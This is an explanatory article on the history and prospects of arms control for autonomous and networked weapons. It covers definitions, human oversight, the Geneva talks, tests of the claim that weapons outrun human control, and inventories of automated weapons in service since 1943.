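# Historical precedent for arms control of autonomous and networked military systems

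## Autonomy, human oversight and arms control

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Simple examples, such as landmines and the automatic guns that warships carry against incoming missiles, have long existed. Cheaper sensors and computing now let armed forces give drones and gun turrets the same ability, and data links let them connect many such machines. Some analysts conclude that weapons are becoming too fast, too small and too numerous for people to oversee. No treaty yet restricts autonomous weapons as a class, though governments have discussed limits in Geneva since 2014. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text that defines the weapons.

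Arms control is agreed or tacit restraint between states in developing, holding, deploying or using weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) traces attempts at it from ancient prohibitions through crossbows, poison gas and submarines to modern missiles, with some lasting successes and many failures. This record is the best evidence on whether limits on autonomy could hold. Interpreting it requires some care with terms, because diplomats, soldiers and engineers use the same words for different things.

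### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls these two steps the critical functions. A weapon that flies and navigates by itself does not meet this definition if a person picks what it hits. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this the standard view and finds versions of it among governments and campaigners against the weapons. The US Department of Defense includes weapons whose operators can override them, so supervision alone does not exclude a weapon.

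A landmine is an autonomous weapon of the crudest kind. A soldier chooses where to lay it, but after that nobody supervises it, and it explodes when anyone steps on its pressure plate, whether soldier or child.

A ship's close-defence gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, tracks incoming missiles and fires at those that meet preset criteria, because a human gunner would react too late. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, prefers to call this gun automatic because it sits on a ship, shoots at objects and repeats programmed actions within tight limits, whereas the weapons that worry Sauer would roam open and changing surroundings for long periods. Sauer admits that the contrast is artificial, since autonomy is a matter of degree, and Lundgren and Wood also see no clear technical break. Counting the gun as an autonomous weapon also has a practical benefit, because its years of service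 then provide evidence about how people manage such weapons.

With a remotely piloted drone, a person at a distant control station chooses the target and releases the weapon, even if an autopilot flies the aircraft. If jamming cuts the radio link and onboard software then picks a target and strikes it, the same aircraft is an autonomous weapon. Sauer lists the weakness of that link and the delay it adds among the main reasons for building in autonomy.

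A program that recommends targets is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. Because it does not apply force, it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, even when it does nearly all of the target selection. Much of the difficulty with human oversight in current wars comes from such programs.

States have an interest in how autonomous weapons are defined. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said it neither had nor planned any fully autonomous weapons. As Lundgren and Wood observe, such a strict definition serves a political aim but is less useful. The states that met in Geneva in September 2026 chose a less strict one. According to a United Nations transcript, their chair explained that the agreed definition depends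 on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had declined wording about a weapon's purpose or primary function. A government therefore cannot exempt a weapon by calling it defensive. The chair also distinguished between cases where the attackers identify a particular formation themselves and cases where they give the system a category of targets and it chooses among them. A weapon used in the second way falls within the definition.

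Lundgren and Wood object that this approach is too broad. They argue that the agreed text covers any system capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life, and that falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill. On their reading, a great many weapons that engage only objects would count as lethal autonomous weapons.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a weapon's attacks. A person in the loop, such as a drone pilot, must approve each attack. A person on the loop, such as a crew member supervising the Phalanx, can stop an attack that the machine starts. A person out of the loop, such as a soldier who has laid a mine, can neither approve nor stop an attack.

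Phrases such as "in the loop" describe a person's authority, which is a poor guide to what that person knows or has time to do. For arms control, human oversight means people's ability to understand, direct and stop a system's use of force in time to affect the outcome. An officer who has seconds to approve a target, cannot see the evidence behind it and has forty more waiting is formally in the loop but exercises little oversight. A gun crew that has set sensible limits in advance and is watching an empty stretch of sea may exercise much more.

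Research on automation gives reasons to expect the first situation often. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reviews this research. Operators watch a system less closely the more reliable it seems, a tendency researchers call automation bias. If a system is prone to false alarms, they ignore it even when it is right. A person who has only been monitoring a system also struggles to understand a sudden crisis in time to act. The study attributes two friendly-fire incidents with US Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq in 2003 to this last problem. The commander in charge described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

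Users of decision-support software may come to treat the computer as the legitimate authority and feel less responsible for the consequences, an effect Boulanin and colleagues call a moral buffer. Most of this evidence comes from aviation and air defence. It explains how human approval can become a formality, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in targeting.

Good supervision also takes people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans a group of robots needs:

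N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_h is the number of humans, N_v the number of vehicles and N_p the number of payloads on them, and the added one is a safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. The rule predates today's software and may well be too demanding now, but it shows why oversight is hard to combine with large numbers, because an army that wants many drones is usually short of operators.

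People can also exercise control before an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues divide control measures into limits on the weapon (which targets, what area, how long), limits on its surroundings (keeping civilians out) and supervision during use. Every autonomous weapon they examined relied on some mixture of these. Fences and warning signs around minefields are a failed attempt to control the surroundings.

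Diplomats have tried to capture this in the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The wording has wide support, but states still dispute how much human judgement an attack requires. The Pentagon's preferred wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is looser; Sauer points out that someone might deem no judgement appropriate in some circumstances. The September 2026 text requires human control and judgement, but Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that this need not mean constant direct control at every phase of use. Russia's delegate told a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that states should choose their own forms of control.

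### What a battle network adds

The examples so far have been single machines, but modern forces increasingly fight with battle networks, in which linked sensors, command software and weapons pass targets to one another. US planners break an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), which Lundgren and Wood use to show where autonomy can enter. Different machines may handle each step, and the risk differs from step to step. Software that follows a vehicle a person has already identified raises fewer problems than software that finds the vehicle for a person to follow.

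A chain of machines can act as an autonomous weapon even if none of them is one individually. Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a truck. One program labels the truck a rocket launcher, and a second ranks it against other targets and assigns it to a missile battery. An officer approves it in a batch of twenty targets, and a missile flies to the coordinates it has received. The drone is unarmed, the programs only recommend, and the missile goes where someone sent it. If the officer is removed, the same machines together select and attack targets without human action.

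*Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva, describes such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. That wording can cover a network, but adding the verb "identify" can narrow the definition. Earlier wording covered systems that "select and engage" a target, and whether to add "identify" was among the most debated issues of a 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The chair's team restored the word. If a machine must perform all three tasks to qualify, the definition could exclude a network in which a person confirms the identification early on and software does everything afterwards.

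Networks also divide human control of an attack among several people, who may each see only part of it. Boulanin and colleagues warn that this can weaken each person's sense of responsibility for the result.

### The laws of war and the Geneva convention

International humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in armed conflict, already applies to these weapons, and its duties fall on people, not machines. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack when the facts change.

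Autonomy makes the laws of war harder to apply because the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. For example, a house with soldiers inside may be a lawful target when the weapon is activated but stop being one if they leave before it strikes. Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack begins at activation, since anyone nearby who fits the target profile is in danger from that moment. On that view, the user must foresee everything the weapon may do until it stops. Other lawyers say the attack begins when the weapon detects a target. Experts also disagree on whether better technology could one day solve the problem or whether the law requires human judgement however good the technology becomes.

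States address such questions mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. The protocol on blinding lasers is a preventive ban, which states agreed before the weapons were in wide use. Many proposals for a protocol on autonomous weapons follow a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some of these weapons and restrict the rest.

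CCW parties decide by consensus, so one determined objector can delay the others. *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) records that by September 2026, 70 parties, a majority, supported negotiating binding rules. Two months later, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in a conference report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the parties settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled.

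### Where arms control acts, and what makes a precedent

States can apply arms control at different stages of a weapon's life. Scharre and Lamberth start with limits on access to technology, which are the aim of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Some agreements, such as the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, ban states from developing, producing or stockpiling a weapon. Others allow the weapon but cap its numbers. States can also restrict where they deploy a weapon, for instance by keeping nuclear arms out of orbit, or how they use it in war.

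States disagree about the stage at which rules on autonomous weapons should apply. The December 2025 draft would have had states take its rules into account in design and development as well as use. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that the final text of September 2026 does not mention design or development, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Rules that cover only use would take effect only after states had built the weapons and trained with them.

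Restraint also varies in legal force. A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary law grows out of what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. A political pledge has no legal force, and tacit restraint needs no document, only the knowledge that the enemy can respond in kind. Governments pay close attention to these distinctions. Turkey, for example, put on record that accepting the September text did not mean recognising its contents as customary law.

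Arms control of any kind is the exception. States need it most when they distrust each other, and the openness that would reassure a rival may also expose weaknesses. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the exceptions to two conditions. First, states must want the limit, which depends above all on the weapon's military value, weighed against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems. Second, the limit must be workable, which requires a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, forces that can respect it in combat, some means of verifying that others comply, and a manageable number of states whose agreement is essential. They drew these factors from cases whose outcomes they already knew, so the list is a reasoned explanation of those cases, and its ability to predict new ones has not been tested.

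A past arms control case is informative about autonomous weapons to the extent that the conditions that produced its outcome also hold for them. Similarity between the weapons is weak evidence. Sauer thinks the comparison with the blinding-laser ban "carries only so far", because autonomy has far more military value and far more civilian research behind it. The similarities are that the ban was also preventive, came under the same convention and answered similar moral objections. Landmines work much like other autonomous weapons, but an army can give up mines without giving up faster air defence or drones that survive jamming.

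Most arms control has dealt with objects such as ships, missiles or shells, but autonomy is a function that armed forces can add to almost any weapon they own. "No gas" was a rule that any soldier could understand. For autonomous weapons, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is, and a rule about degree is much harder to state and to keep. Sauer concludes that arms control will have to address practices rather than hardware. An agreement might, for example, forbid attacks on people without individual human approval. Compliance would be hard to verify, since full autonomy may depend only on a software setting, and a launcher looks the same to an inspector whichever setting is used.

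## The argument from speed, size, numbers and connection

Thomas K. Adams, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, made an early version of the argument that weapons are outrunning human oversight. *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams, 2001) held that coming weapons would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" and would create an environment "too complex for humans to direct". The article appeared in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, which reprinted it in 2011. In further passages quoted in *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009), Adams thought that people were already becoming supervisors who step in only when a system malfunctions, and that technology was leading to a place they "probably are unable to avoid".

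Two earlier articles in the same journal show how Adams reached this view. In *Radical Destabilizing Effects of New Technologies*, Adams (1998) argued that advances in computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology were speeding one another up, with unplanned results. One example was the 1987 stock market crash, which he blamed on computer-driven trading. He also thought it would soon be possible to monitor almost all electronic communication, and that only the processing power to analyse the "oceans of data" was missing.

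*The Real Military Revolution* (Adams 2000) applied this to armies. The US Army was testing a wearable computer and radio for each soldier, and Adams expected squads to have their own flying and crawling robots. He predicted that dozens or hundreds of data feeds would overwhelm commanders, and that opportunities would pass before a request could go up the chain of command. Decisions would move down to squads and individuals, so the army would behave more like a swarm, a group whose members respond to one another and to local conditions without central orders. Simulated birds, for instance, form a flock if each one keeps clear of its neighbours, matches their speed and direction, and heads for the middle of the group. Adams thought swarms adapted well, but he warned that they were hard to control, predict or understand.

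In the 2000 article the power to decide passes from generals to soldiers, who are still people. In the 2001 article it passes to machines. Laid out in steps, the later argument runs roughly like this:

1. Attacks will unfold faster than a person can understand them and respond.
2. Weapons will become too small for people to follow and steer individually.
3. Armed forces will use more weapons than they have people to supervise.
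4. Networks will join weapons and sensors into a system that produces more data and more interactions than any staff can follow.
5. Armed forces will adopt such weapons whether or not anyone likes where they lead.

Conclusion: people will lose the ability to direct the use of force.

The claim about adoption rests on competition between states, but the claims about speed, size, numbers and connection concern machines and human attention. Simple arithmetic can test these claims in large part.

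### Speed

The time before a missile arrives is its distance divided by its speed:

t = d / v

If a ship detects a missile 25 km away and the missile flies at 300 metres per second, the crew has about 83 seconds to respond. At 1,000 metres per second, they have 25 seconds. The distance is realistic for a missile that skims a few metres above the waves, because the curve of the Earth hides it from a radar 20 metres up, however powerful, until it is about 25 km away.

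The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose they need 10 seconds to establish a track, their interceptor needs 5 seconds to fly out, and they want to hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship. This leaves about 52 seconds for a decision against the slower missile and 5 seconds against the faster one. Slightly more than tripling the missile's speed therefore cuts the decision time by a factor of about ten.

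Land forces face similar pressure. Singer describes a US system called C-RAM that shot down rockets and mortar rounds in Iraq and Afghanistan without human command. Singer also cites 2004 US Army research, which found that armed ground robots with a "quickdraw" response were much more effective than unarmed ones that had to call on other weapons to fire. That result suggests armies gain from removing delay even when they could wait.

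Still, speed rules out human approval for only some attacks. A defender has little time because the attacker picks the moment, but an officer planning a strike on a bridge or a fuel depot may have days. Defenders can sometimes get more time. If a patrol aircraft spots the fast missile at 150 km and passes on the warning, the ship has 150 seconds instead of 25.

### Size

A small airframe can carry only so much power, computing and radio equipment. A quadcopter of about 250 grams with an 18 watt-hour battery can fly for half an hour if flying takes 36 watts. Adding a computer that recognises targets in video and draws 9 watts raises the total to 45 watts and cuts the flight to 24 minutes, even ignoring the computer's weight. On a drone with a tenth of the battery and a tenth of the flying power, the same computer would cut the flight from half an hour to less than nine minutes. Chips improve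 every year, but at any given date the smallest drones can run only simpler recognition software.

Radio involves a similar trade-off. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of distance, so doubling the range of a link takes four times the power. A tiny drone that can't spare the power must stay close or send poorer video. Making a drone smaller therefore makes it worse at recognizing targets and gives its operator a worse view of them.

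Smallness also limits what the weapon can do. At 15 metres per second, a drone with 24 minutes of power can get no more than about 22 km from its launch point, and it carries a small charge. Whoever launches it knows roughly how far it can go and when it will stop. Adams was also thinking of programmable machines smaller than a human cell, which his 1998 article discusses. For drones that weigh grams or kilograms, size looks like the weakest of his reasons. It matters mainly because small weapons are cheap enough to use in large numbers.

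### Numbers

The number of operators a force needs depends on how many drones require attention, how long each one takes, and how much time there is:

operators = (drones × seconds of attention per drone) / seconds available

If 1,000 drones each need 30 seconds of an operator's attention within five minutes, the force needs 1,000 × 30 / 300 = 100 operators. That is about one company of soldiers, which a large army can find, so the number of drones alone does not put such an attack beyond human oversight.

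The number of operators needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If all the drones reach their targets within the same minute, the force needs 500 operators. If software filters out nine cases in ten, ten operators are enough for the original five minutes, but the software has then made most of the decisions. Thirty seconds is also little time to work out whether a truck is carrying ammunition or food.

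Older research suggests that people are bad at controlling several machines at once. Singer reports that operators performed about 50% worse on average when they controlled two drones instead of one, and that a NATO study called the goal of one operator for several vehicles "at best, very ambitious". Under one US Army plan, two people would have supervised ten ground robots, which would have needed permission to fire. At that ratio, 1,000 robots would need 200 supervisors. All of this evidence predates 2009. Operators spent more of their effort on steering then, so it is a poor guide to how many targets a person can review today.

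Operators' attention also fades over time. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, describes a US Air Force experiment in which service members watched a screen and judged whether small aircraft icons were flying towards or away from each other. Accuracy fell by about 5 percent for every ten minutes after the first ten, reaching 85 percent by minute 40. An army that wants alert operators throughout a long battle will therefore need several shifts.

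Armies often buy robots to save staff, which requires one person to supervise many machines. They may save fewer staff than they expect. Armed Forces Journal's *The autonomy paradox* (2011) argued that unmanned systems had not reduced the military's need for people, and Herr notes that hundreds of people support each drone mission. But most of those people work in analysis or maintenance, so a force can have many staff and still have very few who can stop an attack.

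### Connection

Without a data link, nobody can intervene after launch. Human control at a distance therefore depends on connection, and Adams gives this too little weight.

But an enemy can jam the link. If an operator is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 1 km from it, the jamming signal arrives 100 times stronger. Switching rapidly between frequencies helps protect the link, as do directional antennas, though these are hard to fit on a small airframe. Jammers can also be cheap. Gentry (2002), in *Doomed to Fail*, noted that a Russian company was selling a four-watt jammer for GPS, the satellite navigation system, for less than $4,000.

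A drone that loses its link can go home, crash or carry on alone. Only carrying on completes the mission, so heavy jamming, as in Ukraine, gives militaries a reason to want autonomy. Officers told Singer that they disliked taking people out of the loop but needed a backup for when communications failed. Rebecca Grant's *The Autonomy Question* (2014), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, suggested that aircraft might need full autonomy if an enemy hacked or disrupted their satellite links. A pilot who loses contact can fall back on the established rules of engagement and on what is visible from the cockpit, as Armed Forces Journal's *Unmanned limits* explains, while a drone has only its software.

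When the links do work, they can deliver more video than people can easily watch. A hundred drones that each film for ten hours a day produce 1,000 hours of video a day, and it would take 125 analysts on eight-hour shifts to watch it once. Grant observes that unmanned aircraft generated much of the data that the Air Force then wanted machines to process. The volume of data gives people who supervise weapons over these links a reason to hand part of the supervision to software.

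The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of machines. Ten machines form 45 pairs, and 1,000 machines form 499,500. The machines in most pairs will never affect each other, but engineers cannot test every combination to find the exceptions. This is the strongest part of Adams's argument about complexity.

Some later writers expect the overload to remove people from headquarters before it removes them from the front. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* argues that AI is already better at the mental work of war than robots are at the physical work, so machines could more plausibly replace people in executive roles. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* describes a "hyperwar" in which human decisions may be almost absent. If these writers are right, decision-support systems could bring about much of what Adams feared, and a treaty covering only autonomous weapons would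 not restrict them.

### Does losing each shot mean losing oversight?

Even if the claims about speed, size, numbers and connection are all true, the conclusion rests on the false assumption that overseeing force means attending to each attack as it happens. People can also oversee force by setting limits beforehand. A ship's captain might authorise the guns to fire for the next 20 minutes at anything flying low and faster than an airliner from a sector closed to civilian traffic. The captain may have had all morning to think about that order, even though the guns will have only 25 seconds to respond to an attack.

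*Meaningful human command* (2023) builds on this idea by proposing "advance control directives", which would keep a commander responsible for a weapon that acts alone within bounds of time and space, without requiring constant direct control. Something similar could work for swarms. AIN (2014), an aviation news outlet, reported on a paper in which human controllers keep "mission-level control" while the machines handle the details. The Pentagon's 2012 directive already contained a similar rule. Grant reports that it requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagement within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Grant adds that a broad reading of the commander's intent could become "a long leash".

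*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* goes further and proposes that people certify systems instead of controlling them in use. One of its examples is the accidental American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three journalists. People had planned that strike in advance, which shows that time to think does not guarantee a correct decision. The example is also a reason for caution about limits set in advance, because they too depend on what planners know.

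Such limits weaken as missions get longer and settings less predictable. A simple model shows how quickly. Let r be the rate at which objects that the software would mistake for targets turn up, per square kilometre per hour. If a weapon searches an area A for a time T, then on average:

mistaken encounters = r × A × T

If r is 0.001 mistaken encounters per square kilometre per hour, a weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for 15 minutes will average 0.025 mistaken encounters per mission, or about one every 40 missions. A weapon with the same software that searches 1,000 square kilometres for ten hours will average ten per mission.

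In practice r is also uncertain. It is much higher in a city than on the open sea, it can change after launch if refugees start using a road, and an enemy will try to raise it with decoys. Boulanin and colleagues, writing for SIPRI, similarly warn that autonomy puts more distance "in time, space and understanding" between a decision to use force and its consequences. No estimate will include every failure. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that autonomous weapons may fail in ways that nobody anticipates, and that pairing them with people would not by itself prevent unintended harm.

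Adams's conclusion therefore seems right about some missions and wrong about others. People can oversee a gun that guards a ship for 20 minutes even if nobody approves its shots, but they probably can't oversee a drone that hunts for vehicles across a populated district all night, out of radio contact.

### What the sceptics get right

Herr's reply to predictions that humans will become obsolete starts with the 1960s, when American planners expected air-to-air missiles to make dogfighting skills unimportant. They largely stopped specialised combat training and bought the F-4 fighter without an internal gun. In the first half of the air war over Vietnam, the United States lost one aircraft for every two it shot down. The Air Force responded by improving its technology and saw no gain. The Navy founded the TOPGUN training school, and from 1970 to 1973 it shot down more than 12 aircraft for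 each one it lost. This is good evidence that human skill can keep its value when weapons get faster, but weaker evidence about oversight, because flying one fighter well is a different task from directing hundreds of machines.

Herr also expected people to outperform computers at the hardest mental tasks until at least 2030, and pointed to chess tournaments in which teams of humans and computers beat computers playing alone. But chess programs now gain little from a human partner, and driverless taxis recognise the traffic lights that Herr thought image recognition could not reliably find. AI has already overtaken people at many demanding reasoning tasks, so a case for keeping people involved can't depend on machines being less clever than people.

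Herr's point about hacking has held up better. In a wargame Herr describes, players defended an island chain by attacking an approaching fleet's command systems with malicious software. If such attacks work, autonomous weapons are especially vulnerable, because nobody is there to notice a problem and the machine's own reports may be false. This vulnerability, which Herr calls the cyber-autonomy paradox, gives armies a self-interested reason to keep people close to their weapons.

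People are useful in that role only if they have time and independent information. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had both in 1983, when a satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than a handful of missiles, saw that ground radar did not confirm the report, and correctly declared a false alarm.

Gentry doubted that the networks would work. He noted that about 95 percent of US military communications travelled over commercial networks, and that a failure in January 2000, with no enemy involved, nearly shut down National Security Agency headquarters for more than three days. The armed services also kept buying incompatible equipment, with planned purchases reportedly worth $36 billion. Sensors could not detect a person's motives, and opponents could hide from them in forests or among civilians.

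If Gentry is right, the tightly connected battlefield that Adams described will often lose its connections. That undermines the claim that networks will overwhelm people with data, but it doesn't secure human control, because an army that can't trust its network has more reason to let each weapon choose its own targets. Gentry's remark about motives is the more serious problem for autonomy, since the law protects a farmer who carries a rifle against thieves, and a camera may detect the rifle but not his reason for carrying it.

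### Predictions that later evidence can check

Adams's argument and the replies to it lead to different expectations about how armies will behave.

1. If speed is the main pressure, automation should go furthest where time is shortest, as in missile defence. If armies also hand over attacks that they could plan at leisure, something else is driving them.
2. If people can't keep up with numbers, the count of weapons per operator should rise as drones get cheaper. If armies train operators as fast as they buy drones, Adams was wrong on this point or at least early.
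3. Heavy jamming should move target selection into the weapon. It would count against Adams if armies instead found links that an enemy can't jam and kept a person in charge.
4. As battle networks grow, officers should spend less time on each recommendation and reject fewer of them.
5. If advance limits work, accidents should be rare in short missions over small, uncluttered areas and more common elsewhere. Frequent accidents with tightly limited weapons would suggest that the limits offer less protection than their supporters think.
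6. Some forecasts came with dates. According to Singer, the US Joint Forces Command suggested in 2005 that autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years. The US Air Force's 2009 plan, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, anticipated automatic target engagement between 2015 and 2025. Herr expected planning, intelligence analysis and command to remain with people in 2030.

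## Automated weapons in service since 1943

Armed forces delegated parts of an attack to machines long before anyone proposed restricting autonomous weapons. Their experience helps test the predictions about speed, numbers and human attention, although most of the detailed evidence is American and concerns defensive weapons.

### Homing torpedoes and SAGE

In May 1943, aircraft hunting German submarines began dropping a torpedo that steered itself. The Mk-24, nicknamed Fido, carried underwater microphones around its middle and turned towards the noise of a submarine. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written by former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work for the Washington think tank CNAS, calls it the first mass-produced American weapon to automate part of an attack. Fido automated only the final approach, so that it could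 follow a submarine that turned or dived after the drop. The crew still had to find the submarine and decide to attack it, but they could do nothing more after releasing the torpedo.

Germany had a similar torpedo, the Wren, which ran straight for 400 metres before switching on its microphones. *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017) calls it the world's first autonomously guided munition. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) treats it as less novel, because submarine crews fired it at ships they had already found and its sensor only corrected their aim. By that reasoning, neither torpedo selected its own target.

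That seems right as long as nothing else is within range of the sensor. A homing weapon pursues whatever matches its signal, and the match can be crude. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* quotes the researcher Heather Roff, who says the Buk missile is good at finding aircraft but worse at telling a military transport from an airliner. Roff thinks whoever shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014 may have misread the launcher's radar and mistaken the airliner for a military transport.

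Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945 pushed the US military towards automated air defence, and the threat of atomic bombers made it urgent. SAGE, the network that controlled US air defence from the late 1950s, automated the work that precedes firing. Its computers combined reports from radars around the edges of the country into tracks of individual aircraft, and showed operators which defences were within range. Operators still ordered each interception, though SAGE could later send updates directly to the firing units. In current terms, SAGE was a battle network built around a decision-support system, so this arrangement is almost seventy years old.

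### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

The Phalanx gun automates the whole attack. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), its computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects whose speed is within a preset range, which the crew can change. The crew also decide when to switch the gun on, and can stop it. The version on ships can fire at small attack boats as well as missiles, but the land version engages only rockets, shells and other airborne projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen think the main reason is that a mistake on land is more likely to harm bystanders.

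Aegis, a combat system for warships, and Patriot, a land-based missile defence system, both entered service in the 1980s and cover much larger areas. Their computers detect, track and rank threats, and can also fire at them. Crews can run both systems in the loop or on the loop. The on-the-loop mode is for raids too large or fast to handle one target at a time. Aegis crews reserve full automation for defending themselves against anti-ship missiles. CNAS notes that both systems can quickly return to manual control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

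Crews supervising a weapon have less control over an individual shot than the phrase "on the loop" suggests. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the crew may be unable to prevent the first wrong engagement, although they can prevent the next one. Because they are on the same ship or base as the weapon, they can also disable the hardware if its software fails or an enemy hacks it, which an operator on another continent cannot do.

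Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, leave the crew no time even to veto a shot, though the crew can switch the system off. According to figures that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite, a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. To stop one fired from 10 metres, the system must react in half a millisecond. A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds just to respond to a flash of light.

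### What the inventories count

Boulanin and Verbruggen's study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, includes the most detailed count of such weapons before the 2020s. They used open sources to record military systems with autonomous functions in 12 countries, including unarmed robots and systems still in development. By April 2017 they had 381, of which 154 used autonomy for at least part of the targeting process:

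- 49 could attack without the direct involvement of an operator.
- 50 helped a person who made the decision to attack.
- 31 helped a person too, but might also have been able to attack by themselves.
- 24 passed information about targets to other weapons or to commanders. All but one of these were unarmed, and the status of the last was unknown.

About 13 percent of the systems (49) could attack without further human action. If all 31 unclear cases could too, the total would rise to 80, or 21 percent. The figure of 49 is also uncertain because, according to a footnote, open sources did not show whether the recognition software was connected to automatic fire control. The footnote may be misplaced, since it would make more sense beside the 31 unclear cases.

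Most of the 49 protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. The main types differ a good deal in what they attack and how much people control them:

| Type | Targets | Extent in 2017 | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | Missiles, rockets, aircraft | At least 89 countries had them | Approves or supervises, depending on the mode |
| Active protection | Anti-tank rockets and missiles | 17 models, 7 of them in use | Can switch the system off |
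| Sentry guns | People | 3 models, 1 of them retired | Approves fire in practice |
| Loitering weapons with an autonomous mode | Mainly radars | 4 operational models, all Israeli | None after launch in that mode |

Loitering weapons are drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it. They were the only offensive type in the study that could find and attack targets unaided. The oldest of the four, Israel's Harpy, flies to an area its users have chosen and searches for radar signals. Radars are convenient targets for a machine because they emit signals and few civilian objects resemble a military radar. Recognition software did much worse with visual targets. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that it could usually identify only large, distinct objects such as tanks and aircraft, and that false detections rose sharply in bad weather or against a cluttered background.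 Software has improved greatly since then, so their findings help explain why autonomy spread where it did but don't show what it can do today.

Roff's dataset, begun after the Red Cross asked for better information on existing weapons, takes another approach. By November 2016 it covered 284 deployed systems from major manufacturers in the five largest arms-exporting countries: the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, reports that Roff coded each system for about 20 capabilities, such as navigation, homing and target identification. A set of slides on the project, Roff and Moyes (2017), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, explains how Roff combined them into three indices, for self-mobility, self-direction and self-determination. Each is a weighted sum scaled to a maximum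 of 1, which one can write as:

index = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here x is usually 1 if the weapon has a capability and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight of that capability. Most "smart" weapons scored high for moving and for finding targets. Few if any could set their own goals, plan or learn, the abilities in the third index. Newer systems were improving mainly in communication and target identification. Conn reports these trends but doesn't count the weapons that could attack without further human action, so there is no figure to compare with SIPRI's 49.

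An index of capabilities can also rank weapons in the wrong order. Self-mobility covers four capabilities, which are movement, persistence, navigation and homing. With equal weights, a cruise missile that can move, navigate and home scores 0.75, and a gun bolted to a ship scores 0. Yet the gun may choose its own targets, while a person has chosen the missile's target in advance. Roff's second index should capture some of this difference, but the coder has to decide what "selecting" a target means. Roff complained that the Pentagon's definition leaves unclear whether "select" means anything more than "detect".

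Some counts differ widely because studies classify weapons differently. Scharre and Horowitz found at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive weapons with a supervised autonomous mode, while SIPRI found 89 countries with automatic air defences. Scharre and Horowitz also identified only one operational loitering weapon that selected its own targets, while SIPRI listed four two years later. Some of the increase may be real, but three of the four also have a mode in which a person controls the attack, so a researcher could reasonably exclude them.

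Inventories don't show how people use the weapons. South Korea's Super aEgis II sentry gun can fire at people without approval, but its manufacturer told reporters that every customer had set it to require an operator's command. Azerbaijan reportedly kept a person in the loop when it used Israel's Harop loitering weapon against Armenian targets in 2016. A dataset records both weapons as capable of autonomous attack, and it lists each model once regardless of how many an army owns.

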